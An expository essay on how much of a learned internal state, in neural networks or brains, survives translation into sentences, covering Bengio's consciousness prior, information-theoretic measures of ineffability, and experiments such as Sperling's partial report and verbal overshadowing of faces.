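# Translating learned internal states into sentences, and what the translation loses

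## A compact internal state and the sentence that reports it

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. While it runs, it holds what it has taken in so far as numbers, often many thousands at once. Researchers have asked for some years whether these numbers can be turned into sentences, so that a person could read what the network has registered instead of inferring it from behaviour. The same question arises for brains. The difficulty is like that of describing a face to a stranger, who may be unable to pick it out of a crowd even if every word of the description is correct.

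A *vector* is an ordered list of numbers. A weather station might send out the vector (14, 80, 3) for a temperature of 14 degrees, a humidity of 80 per cent and a wind of 3 metres per second. Neural networks compute with vectors in stages called *layers*. Each layer multiplies the entries of the previous layer's vectors by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the new vectors on. The weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them a little after each batch of examples to reduce the network's errors. During training, the vectors in the middle layers come to encode information that helps with the task, for instance that a picture contains fur or that a sentence is a question. An encoding produced by training rather than designed by a person is a *learned representation*.

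Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude, process text as *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. The software gives each token a vector, and the model's layers then rework these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. An *activation* is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token position. A model with fifty layers that reads two hundred tokens produces ten thousand activations before it predicts the next word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account by the company that makes Claude, describes this process as words going in, long lists of numbers in the middle, and words coming out.

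We can read the weather station's vector because someone decided in advance what each entry stands for, but no one did that for an activation. A concept such as "rabbit" usually appears as a pattern across many entries, and each entry takes part in many patterns. Two networks that learn from the same text but start from different random weights can arrange their patterns differently, so a dictionary for one may be useless for the other. When a network runs normally, only its later layers use an activation, and they work without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as rich in information but, as raw numbers, "opaque to a human reader". Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, write a brain's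 state as a vector with one number for the activity of each neuron, and nobody could read that vector either.

### Bengio's three functions

Perhaps no one needs to translate the whole state. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed that a learning agent should keep a very small extract of its internal state, and suggested that this extract would go into words fairly easily. The proposal is in Bengio (2017), *The Consciousness Prior*. (A prior is an assumption that a learner brings to the data before it has seen any.)

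Bengio's proposal is inspired by global workspace theory, which the cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. Baars held that many unconscious processes run in the brain in parallel. Only a few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all the other processes, and a person is conscious of those pieces at that moment. Bengio adopts this bottleneck but leaves aside the sense of self and the felt quality of experience. His "conscious state" is therefore defined by its function, and "compact state" is a less loaded name for it. It is drawn from a much larger state, which he calls the representation state.

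Take a woman who walks into her kitchen to make coffee. Milk is rising in a pan on the stove, the radio is playing, rain runs down the window, and a pair of wet boots stands by the door. In Bengio's scheme her representation state comes from the function

hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The subscript t counts moments. The term sₜ is what her senses deliver at moment t (for a robot it might be a camera frame), and hₜ₋₁ is the representation state from the moment before. F is a recurrent neural network, which takes its own last output as part of its next input. Because of that loop, hₜ can hold information about things she no longer sees or hears. For example, she heard the front door a minute ago, so the boots mean that her son is home. The vector hₜ is very large and covers the pan, the radio, the rain, the boots and everything else she could attend to, whether or not she does. Bengio wants training to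 "disentangle" it, so that a simple operation can extract one factor, such as the height of the milk, without the others.

A second function makes the extract:

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

C is an attention mechanism, which scores each element of hₜ for relevance and passes on those with high scores. It also takes the previous compact state, cₜ₋₁, as an input. She was thinking of coffee, so the milk is relevant and the boots much less so. The last input, zₜ, is random noise, so the same kitchen and the same previous thought can lead to a different selection on another occasion. Bengio includes the noise so that the agent can use the process to explore interpretations, try out plans and imagine futures. Suppose that C selects the milk, its height in the pan and the next few seconds. The rest of the system couldn't use the value "high" on its own, so the mechanism should also copy a key, a label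 that identifies the value as the height of the milk. Bengio compares such keys to variable names in a program.

Then comes speech:

uₜ = U(cₜ, uₜ₋₁)

Here uₜ is the utterance, uₜ₋₁ is the previous one, and U is another recurrent network. If the woman has just called "I left the milk on", she can now call "It's about to boil over", using "it" to refer to the milk.

### Selection and wording

The equation for U does not include the representation state h, so anything C leaves out can reach the listener only if attention selects it later. Information is therefore lost at two steps, *selection* (from h to c) and *wording* (from c to u). Ji, Bengio and colleagues later made a similar distinction in a formal model, between information lost on the way into working memory and information lost in verbal report.

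In the kitchen example, the rain is lost in selection. It was in h but never entered c, so U could not put it into words. Details that do enter c can also be lost. Suppose the woman was vividly aware of the milk's skin wrinkling and lifting at one edge. That was in c, but "It's about to boil over" does not convey it. Someone who hears only the sentence cannot tell whether a missing detail never entered c or was lost when c was put into words. A question can help distinguish the two. If someone asks her whether it is raining, her attention shifts, a new compact state forms, and she can answer. If someone asks her exactly how the milk looked, she may talk for a minute without the listener being able to draw it.

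Bengio leaves open what C should select. One could train the attention mechanism to pick elements B from which the agent can predict other elements A, by maximizing the probability P(A | B). Bengio considers this goal insufficient, because the mechanism would settle on trivially predictable pairs, such as a stove's position now and a second ago, which don't help anyone understand or do anything. He suggests that the agent's rewards should ultimately determine the selection, with some pressure towards variety. This leaves a gap for anyone who hopes to learn about a system from its sentences. A selection that serves the agent's goals will pick out what is useful to the agent, and an outside inspector may want to know something different.

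Some of the contents of h may be almost impossible to select. Bengio borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and goes step by step. Knowing that a move in Go is good belongs to System 1, and Bengio describes such knowledge as difficult to verbalize. A player can report that the move is good but can't report most of the reasons.

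### Three claims about wording

About the step from c to u, Bengio claims first of all that it is easy: there should be "a fairly simple transformation of conscious states into natural language sentences". His reason is a likeness of form. A compact state joins a handful of concepts, and so does a sentence. In the 2019 revision of the paper he puts this in the language of probability. Let S be the set of all the high-level variables that the agent can think about. He assumes that their joint probability is a product of factors,

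P(S) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … / Z

where each Sⱼ is a small subset of the variables, each factor fⱼ is a number that is large when the values in its subset go well together and small when they do not, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A factor might tie together milk, high heat and boiling over. Every factor touches few variables, and each should state a strong dependency, since a weak one would not be worth having. The same holds of sentences: few words, and a claim strong enough to be worth uttering. This small-factor assumption is the "prior" of the paper's title.

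The argument is attractive but somewhat circular. Bengio motivates the small factors by pointing to the structure of natural language (and of the facts and rules in older, symbolic AI), then concludes that states with this structure will map easily onto natural language. He is partly assuming that the two fit. They could still fit, and building an agent with such states would test this.

He also claims that the mapping loses information, because the compact state is generally richer than the sentence. His examples are visual imagery and artistic expression, both hard to put into words. The mapping can be simple, in that U does little computation, and still lose information by sending many different states to the same sentence. Rounding a temperature to the nearest degree is simple, for example, but the decimals can't be recovered afterwards. A verbalization of c that is reliable and takes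 little computation could therefore still be a poor record of it, and his examples suggest it would be poorest for states that are hard to put into words.

A sentence also produces a compact state in the listener or reader, but which state depends on the context and the person. The woman's son, standing next to the stove, takes "It's about to boil over" as a request to turn off the gas. A friend on the telephone learns only why she is about to hang up. Both heard her correctly, but the sentence conveyed less than she had in mind, and each filled in the rest from what they already knew. Readers of a written report about a machine do the same, usually without noticing.

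All three claims are about c, whereas an activation from the middle of a language model is more like a slice of h. No attention mechanism has reduced it to a few elements for reporting, and ordinary training does not reward a model for having activations that can be put into a sentence. Researchers have begun to test whether real models contain anything like a small reportable state. Until that is known, anyone who translates activations has to do the selection and the wording together, and cannot count on the ease that Bengio expects when only the wording remains.

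### Why an agent should be able to put its state into words

One of Bengio's two reasons for wanting the map is explanation. People often complain that deep networks provide no explanation of what they do, and an agent with a compact state and a function U could more easily put its high-level state into words.

The other, more ambitious reason concerns learning. Requiring the elements of c to correspond to utterances also influences F, the network that builds the representation state, making that state's elements more likely to match concepts that a single word or phrase can express. Sentences from other speakers, such as a human teacher, then weakly supervise the learner. For example, when someone says "milk" while the milk is rising, the learner gets a hint that milk should have its own element. Bengio thinks it reasonable to suppose that language also helps people build sharper representations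 and learn faster in this way.

The two reasons conflict somewhat, because an explanation needs a sentence that fits the state as it is, while under the learning argument, training would change the state until sentences fit it. An agent trained this way might well be easier to interpret, but its legibility would tell us little about networks trained without that pressure. The pressure also applies only to what passes through c, so the rest of h could stay as obscure as before.

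The paper reports no experiments to support any of this. It closes by advising researchers to begin with toy problems where the right concepts are already known, and to leave language out at first, so that any good concepts the agent discovers must be due to the training method. Bengio's example is a pile of blocks near the edge of a table. It is nearly impossible to predict where each block will land but easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table, and an agent with a compact state should learn to make the easy and useful prediction. Such an experiment would test the value of selection and leave the claims about wording for later. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of the field, says Bengio's bottleneck lets agents communicate their high-level states better and makes those states more interpretable, but in the original paper this is only a prediction.

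Bengio posted the paper in October 2017 and revised it in December 2019. He kept the passage on language almost word for word, including the simple transformation, the loss, the imagery and the differing readers. He changed the input sₜ to xₜ, added the contents of memory as an input to C, so that cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁, zₜ), and made the compact state a small set of elements. More important for translating states into sentences, he took the conscious aspects of cognition to be those that people can report through language, and he called for "a direct two-way mapping" between the attended elements and utterances.

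Both additions tie the state more closely to the sentence, and both are hard to reconcile with the claim about imagery. If being conscious means being reportable, the claim that conscious states are easy to report adds little. And a strict two-way mapping would lose nothing. Reading "report" loosely can reconcile the passages: the woman can report *that* she has an image of the milk, and her sentence can match the state on which things are involved, without conveying the finer content of the image. Bengio does not spell this out. The original abstract included a warning that conscious states may be richer than a sentence can easily express. The new abstract omits this warning but keeps the remark that mapping such states to language is natural, so people who read only the new abstract will miss that part of the view.

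### Brainish, an inner language richer than English

Lenore and Manuel Blum, two theoretical computer scientists, also start from Baars's workspace, but they expect its contents to be quite unlike sentences. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2021) defines a "Conscious Turing Machine", in which many processors compete to place a single chunk of information in a short-term memory that broadcasts it to them all. The processors communicate in an inner language called Brainish. Its phrases, called gists, can carry images, sounds, touch and wordless thoughts, and the Blums hold that Brainish is much richer and more expressive than English or Chinese. They point to dreams, in which the brain creates a whole visible world from gists while the senses are shut off.

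*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) describes a later version of the model in which a gist has at most eight Brainish words, so the bottleneck is about as narrow as Bengio's. But each word points to an earlier broadcast in the life of that particular machine. The machine's first word for pain points to the moment just after birth when its oxygen gauge triggered an alarm. Brainish therefore differs from one machine to the next, and the Blums' labels, such as BRIGHT_COLOR, SWEET_TASTE and CRUNCHY, are English translations.

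The argument from dreams relies on introspection and does not measure how much richer than English such a language would be. *Brainish* (Liang, 2022) makes the idea more concrete with a simple version that combines words, images and audio in shared representations, and tests it on prediction and retrieval tasks with real datasets. Those tests are evidence about whether a mixed code is useful to a machine, but they do not measure how much of it would survive translation into English. Still, the Blums' model gives a reason to doubt Bengio's inference from "small" to "easy to say". An eight-word gist is as short as a sentence, but someone who reads it in English gets the label for the pain without the broadcast it points to.

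## How much of a state a sentence can carry

Bengio holds that a sentence loses part of the state behind it, and the Blums hold that Brainish is much richer than English, but they don't give amounts. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to measure information. His unit is the *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. We can use bits to measure how much of a state a sentence carries, provided we know which states are possible and how probable each one is.

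### Uncertainty before and after a sentence

Suppose that the milk on the stove can be in only four states. It is still with probability 1/2, steaming with probability 1/4, rising slowly with probability 1/8 and rising fast with probability 1/8. A man in the next room wants to find out which, using yes-or-no questions. He does best to start by asking whether the milk is still, because half the time that settles it. If it isn't, he asks whether it is steaming, and if it isn't steaming either, whether it is rising slowly. On average he needs 1.75 questions. Shannon's *entropy* gives the same number:

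H(X) = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

X is the unknown state, p(x) is the probability of a particular state x, and Σ means summing over all the states. Entropy is zero when one state is certain. With N possible states, it is highest when all are equally likely, where it equals log₂ N. Four equally likely states therefore have an entropy of 2 bits. Shannon also proved that any code that lets a receiver recover every message must use at least as many bits on average as the entropy, and that the best such code comes within one bit of it (Grünwald and Vitányi, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2008).

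Now the woman at the stove calls out. She says "It's fine" if the milk is still or steaming, and "It's about to boil over" if it is rising at all. *Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once someone knows Y, which here is her sentence. After "It's about to boil over", slow and fast are equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. After "It's fine", still is twice as likely as steaming, and 0.92 bits remain. He hears "It's fine" three times out of four, so the average is about 0.94 bits. The sentence has removed the rest of the original 1.75 bits, and this amount is the *mutual information*:

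I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The sentence carries about 0.81 bits of information about the milk and loses about 0.94 bits. From here on, "information lost" means the uncertainty about the state that remains once the reader knows the sentence.

Nothing anyone does to the sentence afterwards can reduce that loss. If the sentence Y comes from the state X, and someone produces Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

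This is the *data processing inequality*. Z could be a summary, a French translation or a ten-thousand-word essay. The essay may describe the milk in great detail, but on average its reader knows no more about the actual pan than someone who heard the original sentence.

The condition "from Y alone" matters because listeners such as the son beside the stove have other sources. If W is what he sees, his remaining uncertainty is H(X|Y,W), which may be zero, but he gets the missing detail from W, not from the sentence. The same caution applies to reading a vivid report about the inside of a machine. If a writer, human or artificial, has expanded a sparse report into a detailed one without looking at the machine again, the added details are guesses, which may be good but only as good as the writer's general knowledge of such machines.

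### A colour in twenty-four bits

Computers commonly store a colour as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Each number takes 8 bits, so a colour takes 24, and there are 16,777,216 possible colours. Suppose all are equally likely and a speaker has to describe one of them with a basic colour word. Linguists usually count eleven of these in English: black, white, grey, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. One of eleven words carries at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.46, so at least 20.5 bits are lost. If the words divided the colours equally, each would cover about 1.5 million of them. In practice some words cover far more colours than others, which makes the loss larger.

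The speaker can do better with a longer description or a larger vocabulary:

| Description | Number of possible descriptions | Most bits carried | Fewest bits unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic colour word | 11 | 3.46 | 20.54 |
| The same, with "light", "dark" or neither | 33 | 5.04 | 18.96 |
| A name from a paint chart of 1,000 colours | 1,000 | 9.97 | 14.03 |
| Three numbers, each on a scale of 16 steps | 4,096 | 12 | 12 |
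| Three numbers from 0 to 255 | 16,777,216 | 24 | 0 |

The English phrase in the last row, "red 46, green 139, blue 87", specifies the colour completely. Few people who hear it will picture a sea green, though anyone can type it into a computer and look. In information-theoretic terms, the phrase is a perfect description whether or not the listener can picture the colour. Language can therefore always describe a large vector completely, but the description may be as unreadable as the vector.

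Each extra bit doubles the number of descriptions that speaker and listener must be able to tell apart, but the descriptions need not get much longer. A dictionary of 10,000 words yields 100 million ordered pairs, so two words could give every colour its own name. But such short descriptions would work only if speaker and listener had both already learned more than 16 million names.

### Why a continuous state has nameable parts

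Ji and colleagues apply these measures to conscious experience in a paper that appeared in 2023, with the journal version following in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in March 2024. They treat the *richness* of an experience as the information in the conscious state, H(X), and its *ineffability*, or how hard it is to put into words, as the information lost when a person tries, H(X|Y). On this account, ineffability is a matter of degree, and we don't need a non-physical ingredient to explain why descriptions fall short.

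Their explanation of the loss relies on *attractors*, patterns of activity that a network moves towards and then tends to stay in. The network's state is like the position of a ball on hilly ground, although a real network has a dimension for every neuron. Wherever the ball starts on the slopes of a valley, it rolls to the bottom and stops. The bottom is the attractor, and the slopes around it are its *basin of attraction*. A hard enough push from new input or noise can send the ball over a ridge into the next valley.

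There are infinitely many starting positions but perhaps only a few valleys, and no starting position belongs to two of them. The basins therefore divide a continuous space into separate regions that we can number or name. A name identifies the valley without giving its coordinates. Ji and colleagues give the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that a viewer can see in two orientations. People see one or the other, never a mixture, and switch between them abruptly.

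Attractors can appear without anyone designing them. In an experiment that Ji and colleagues describe, Sussillo and Barak (2013) trained a recurrent network to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. The trained network had developed eight attractors, one for each possible combination. The process that roboticists call *symbol emergence* may work similarly. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) gives the example of a robot's gaits. The robot's body and controller settle into a small number of stable ways of moving, which other networks in the robot could treat as "proto-symbols".

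Brain recordings also provide evidence of this. Bathellier and colleagues (2012) recorded from small groups of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice and found that each group had one to three distinct patterns of response, with abrupt jumps between them. A simple classifier identified which sound the mouse had heard with 86.2 per cent accuracy from the patterns alone, and 87.3 per cent from the full, graded activity.

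Some attractors form a continuous line or surface instead of isolated points, like a flat-bottomed trough in which the ball can rest anywhere. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) describes both kinds as idealizations and suggests that real neural systems probably lie somewhere in between. Ji and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting some dimensions of a state stay continuous. A list of names can cover less of a state when more of its dimensions are continuous.

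In *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, Yang (2026) proposes that the brain has a continuous system for perception and movement and a discrete one for symbols, and that conscious access is the translation from the first to the second. Researchers could test this with brain recordings. In the continuous system, activity for turquoise should fall between activity for green and for blue, and two similar greens should produce similar but distinct activity. After translation, only categories should remain, with the two greens treated as equivalent. If Yang is right, much of the loss occurs before a person starts looking for words.

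A name can also restore the state it stands for. Ji and colleagues give the example of a person's face and name. If the face is an attractor, the brain can store the short name, which can later push the network into the right basin, where the network's own dynamics restore the full pattern. One word can therefore bring back a very large vector, but only in a network that already has that attractor.

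### From experience to memory to words

In Ji and colleagues' account, sensory input produces activity in many separate processes, which drives a *trajectory*, X, through working memory (the small store that holds what a person is attending to). The trajectory is a sequence of states that ends near an attractor, A, which produces the verbal message, M. The conscious experience, S, depends on the trajectory, but Ji and colleagues leave open whether the experience includes all of it or only the final part.

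Information is lost when brain activity settles into an attractor, a stable pattern that many different trajectories can reach. The attractor does not reveal which trajectory led to it, so its entropy, H(A), is strictly less than the entropy of the trajectories, H(X). Global workspace theory holds that a pattern must persist for roughly a tenth of a second before other processes in the brain can use it. On this theory, speech could draw on the attractor but not on the passing states before it. If those passing states contribute to experience, people experience more than they can later recall.

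More goes missing in the wording. A message of n characters from an alphabet of 256 carries at most 8n bits, and real English carries far fewer because so much of it is predictable. "Saw a fat cat" has 13 characters, counting spaces, so its limit is 104 bits, and it leaves out the cat's colour, its pose and the room. Ji and colleagues contrast such limits with a brain of up to about 100 billion neurons. The contrast is less telling than it looks, since neurons often fire together and most of what they do at any moment may have nothing to do with the cat. But the order of the steps gives a firmer result. The message depends on the experience only by way of the attractor, so the data processing inequality applies:

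H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A)

People cannot put more of an experience into words than their working memory retained. This agrees with Bengio's scheme, in which the function that produces speech has no access to anything that attention left out.

The model could also explain why people feel they can't fully put an experience into words. An attractor might include a few dimensions that encode the size of its own basin, and hence roughly how much detail was lost on the way to the attractor. The person could then truthfully report that there had been more to the experience without being able to say what. Ji and colleagues use this idea to interpret partial-report experiments, which figure in a dispute over whether people experience more than they can report. They present it as a possibility, and nobody has shown that such dimensions exist.

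### Alice, Bob and Mary

Suppose Alice describes an experience to Bob. Shannon's measures don't suit this case well because they require the probabilities of Alice's states, which Bob doesn't know, and they don't account for what the states are about. In an example from Ji and colleagues, Bob almost always thinks of Beethoven when Alice thinks and talks about tennis. We can infer her thought from his, so the conditional entropy of her thought given his is low, but he hasn't understood her.

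They therefore switch to *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. The first million binary digits of π have a low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program can do little better than list them. The measure applies to a single object and needs no probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate how it differs from entropy with a source that can send only two messages. The source's entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is as complex as a long novel. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it is given y, so if K(x|y) is small, a short program can turn y into x.

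Let P be the probability distribution over Alice's possible states, and Q the one over Bob's. Each depends on how that person's brain works. Ji and colleagues ask how long a program must be to reconstruct Alice's experience s from her message m and from Q. For a given message, they show that

H(S|m) ≤ average K(s|m,Q) ≤ H(S|m) + K(P|Q) + constant

The left-hand side is the uncertainty the message would leave even for someone who knew Alice's distribution exactly. The right-hand side adds K(P|Q), the number of bits needed to get from Bob's distribution to Alice's. If the two distributions are very alike, K(P|Q) is small and Bob's difficulty can exceed the minimum only slightly. Ji and colleagues take this to support the common intuition that people share experiences more easily with others like themselves.

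The result supports only half of that intuition, because K(P|Q) appears in the upper limit and not in the lower one. If H(S|m) is 20 bits, K(P|Q) is 1,000 bits and the constant is negligible, Bob's difficulty lies somewhere between 20 and 1,020 bits. Similarity therefore guarantees that little extra is lost, while dissimilarity only makes a large loss possible. Ji and colleagues discuss a listener who has been blind from birth and hears a description of red. The inequality shows that the loss in this case could be very large, but establishing that it is would take other evidence.

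Ji and colleagues also apply the result to a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen a colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson argued that this must be a non-physical fact, since she already knew all the physical ones. Ji and colleagues put Mary in Bob's place. They argue that memorizing how brains respond to red does not make her own brain respond that way, so her cognition still differs from Alice's, and Alice's description cannot remove the difference. Seeing red does change how Mary's brain behaves. They consider this closest to David Lewis's view that she gains an ability and not a fact.

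The distinction between knowing and being able is plausible, but Kolmogorov complexity may not capture it. The shortest program for getting from Mary to Alice can use anything encoded in Mary's brain, which by assumption includes a complete description of how people with colour vision work. A short program could look up that description and copy it out. Mary might therefore be very close to Alice on this measure and still not know what red is like. An explanation of her case would have to address what her own brain can do with the information. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this, because it sets no limit on the program's running time or method.

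### Bits and purposes

No one has measured these quantities for a person's experience. Calculating entropy would require the probability of every experience the person might have. Kolmogorov complexity is even harder to calculate because, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, no program can compute it for every input. We can use the inequalities to work out in which direction information can flow and where it can be lost, but not how many bits a description of a sunset leaves out. *Now is the time*, a later paper on studying experience through interaction between people, accordingly describes ineffability as "tentatively modelled" in this way.

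The number of bits also depends on how precisely the state is recorded. If a computer stores each of the three colour values with 16 bits instead of 8, the colour takes 48 bits, and the word "green" now omits at least 44.5 of them, although the colour is the same and may look no different to the human eye. For a truly continuous quantity, the number of bits would grow without limit as the precision increased. Ji and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all values have limited precision, as in a computer, but someone has to choose the limit, and some of the bits within that limit will be noise.

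Some researchers doubt that entropy measures richness. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the entropy of brain activity can be high both in experiences full of content and in experiences with almost none. The paper ties richness instead to the complexity of the model of reality that the brain is using. Ji and colleagues define richness by the entropy of the conscious state, not of brain activity as a whole, so the objection does not refute them directly. But it does mean that nobody can infer richness from the entropy of a brain recording alone. Integrated information theory, a rival account of consciousness, departs further from Shannon. According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), it identifies information with meaning, and meaning with the content of an experience as it is for the system itself. On that view, counting what an outside receiver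 can recover would not measure the information in an experience.

Even where the count is sound, a sentence can lose bits without losing anything useful. A driver who asks a passenger about a traffic light needs to know whether it is red, amber or green, which takes at most 1.58 bits. "Red" leaves out more than 20 bits of the exact colour, but the driver doesn't need them. Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* if it keeps all the information in the data about the question at hand. In symbols, if T is what someone wants to know, a sentence Y is sufficient when I(T;Y) = I(T;X), however large H(X|Y) may be. In the mouse recordings, replacing graded activity with a few discrete patterns came close to this standard. It discarded much of the detail but lowered the classifier's accuracy in identifying sounds by only about one percentage point.

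Ji and colleagues suggest that the loss may even be beneficial, since simpler representations can be more robust to noise and can help a learner deal with new situations. They leave this for future work.

A long and accurate description can also fail where a short one succeeds. If the passenger describes the housing of the traffic light, the pole and the reflections on the glass but not which lamp is lit, the driver receives many bits and still doesn't know whether to stop. The total loss is therefore a poor measure of whether a sentence is good enough for a particular use. To judge that, one has to specify the question the sentence should answer and measure how much of the information relevant to it is lost. This is harder for someone inspecting an unfamiliar system, who may not know beforehand which of its properties will matter.

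## What people leave out when they describe images and feelings

Letters are a good first test of what people can report because every letter has a name, so someone who sees a K and says "K" loses almost nothing. If people still can't report letters they were shown a moment ago, something other than vocabulary must be limiting them.

Sperling (1960) studied an old puzzle in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. People who glimpse a card of letters insist that they saw more than they can remember afterwards. Sperling showed five observers a card for 50 milliseconds and had them write down every letter they could. They got 4.3 right on average, with individual averages between about 3.8 and 5.2. The number stayed much the same whether the card held six letters or twelve letters and digits, and whether the flash lasted 15 milliseconds or 500.

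Sperling then asked for only part of the card, much as a teacher estimates how much a student knows from a few questions the student can't predict. His largest cards had three rows of four symbols. Just as the light went out, a high, middle or low tone told observers to write down the top, middle or bottom row. They got about three of the four symbols right. Since they couldn't know which row to prepare, they must have had about three quarters of every row available when the tone sounded. That makes 9.1 of the 12 symbols (40.6 of a possible 53.6 bits), more than twice as many as they could write down when asked for everything.

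Observers soon lost the extra symbols. When the tone came just before the flash, they correctly reported 82 per cent of the symbols in the row. When it came a second after the flash, they reported 38 per cent, or about 4.6 symbols on the whole card, hardly more than in a full report. Some observers also guessed which row they would have to report. One said he stopped attending to the whole card and bet on a single row once the tone came more than 0.15 seconds late. Sperling discouraged this with larger cards and new instructions, but accuracy still declined in all five people. In Bengio's terms, the loss happened in selection, since most of the other letters were gone by the time an observer had written down four.

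### Whether people experience what they can't report

Sperling measured the information available to his observers, which may not be the same as what they consciously saw. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), the philosopher Ned Block argues that we are conscious of more than we can report or think about. He contrasts iconic memory, which holds a detailed impression for a few hundred milliseconds, with working memory, which lasts longer and, he says, probably requires categorization. He associates conscious experience with iconic memory. This fits what some participants in such experiments said, that they seemed to see all the letters.

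Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher defended the opposite view in 2016. They argued that people experience a few items in detail and only a summary of the rest, such as its average colour or the fact that it consists of letters. The scene seems rich because people can see any part of it in detail by looking there. On this view, Sperling's observers experienced "rows of letters", and the tone let them retrieve particular letters from an unconscious store. Block finds it peculiar that anyone could experience a letter without experiencing any particular shape.

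In 2009, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider tested the impression of seeing every letter. They repeated Sperling's task but put false letters in rows that participants did not have to report. Participants still felt that the card had contained only real letters. So the impression can be wrong about the details that are supposed to make the experience rich. But the experiment doesn't rule out Block's view, since people might have seen the false letters and misjudged them in the moment before they faded.

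The tone may also change what people see. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that the brain may take a fraction of a second to settle what a person experiences, so a tone that arrives within that time could make one row more distinct. Multiplying by three would then add up rows from different trials, and no single experience need have contained nine distinct letters. Gross and Flombaum, in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*, likewise deny that the experiments support Block, and question the standard picture of visual memory as a series of stores, each with less capacity than the last.

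The dispute, which Phillips (2016) calls "familiar and enduring" in *No watershed for overflow*, has lasted partly because the evidence consists of reports. Block calls this the "methodological puzzle" of consciousness research. To find out which brain processes produce experience, researchers start with clear cases, in which people report what they experience. They then have to decide whether the machinery for reporting is part of experience, and the clear cases cannot settle this because they all involve that machinery.

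Figures for the flow of information don't settle the dispute either. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, side with Block and compare about 10 million bits per second in the optic nerve with about 190 for a person reading silently. They call this a gap of two orders of magnitude, but their figures differ by a factor of more than 50,000. Cohen and his colleagues could accept both numbers, because a signal in the optic nerve need not be an experience.

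Both sides of the debate over whether visual experience is rich or sparse accept that the visual system briefly holds more than people can report, but they disagree about whether people ever experience the unreported part. Haun, Tononi and colleagues (2017) defend the rich view in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?* The online *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya* suggests looking for this richness in free speech and in drawings by skilled artists. These methods would at least give people more ways to answer than reporting a row of letters does.

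### Putting a face into words

The shapes of faces have no standard names, so the wording matters here too. Tyler, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Let's talk about faces*, seated 51 pairs of students on either side of a screen. Each student saw one photograph, and the pair had to work out by talking whether the photographs showed the same person. They were right 72.5 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50. Students who could see both photographs side by side scored 81.3 per cent.

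Nearly all of this difference came from photographs of two different people. Pairs who talked recognized that the people were different only 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.0 per cent for students who could look. When the photographs showed the same person, talking worked as well as looking (87.1 and 85.7 per cent). One would expect this if the descriptions were accurate but fitted too many faces. Two students who each accurately report brown eyes and a straight nose may wrongly agree that they have the same man.

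The pairs could ask each other questions, but in two earlier studies that Tyler and colleagues describe, information went only one way. Readers of a written description picked the right face out of five 27 per cent of the time, and listeners picked the right one out of ten 23 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different to show how much the conversation helped.

Describing something can also make it harder to recognise later. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second film of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task, writing down American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick out the robber from eight photographs. Those who had described him succeeded less often, an effect the psychologists called *verbal overshadowing*. Chin and Schooler (2008),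 in *Why do words hurt?*, list later experiments that found similar effects for colours, music, voices and abstract figures, and others that did not find the effect for faces.

Later estimates were smaller, and the published literature contained suspiciously many positive results for such small samples. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, which registered their plans before collecting data. One laboratory noticed that the shared instructions had reversed the order of two tasks, so 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again in the order used in the original first study. The rerun showed that the order made a large difference. The table gives the change in correct identifications, in percentage points, among people who described the robber. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence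 interval, which shows how precise the new estimate is.

| Order of tasks after the film | Original | Replication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, puzzle, line-up | −22 | −4.0 | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Puzzle, description, line-up | −25 | −16.3 | −20.5 to −12.1 |

The effect is real but small when people describe the face straight away and then spend 20 minutes on a puzzle before the line-up. It is large when they do the puzzle first, then describe the face and go directly to the line-up. With that order, all 22 laboratories found an effect in the same direction.

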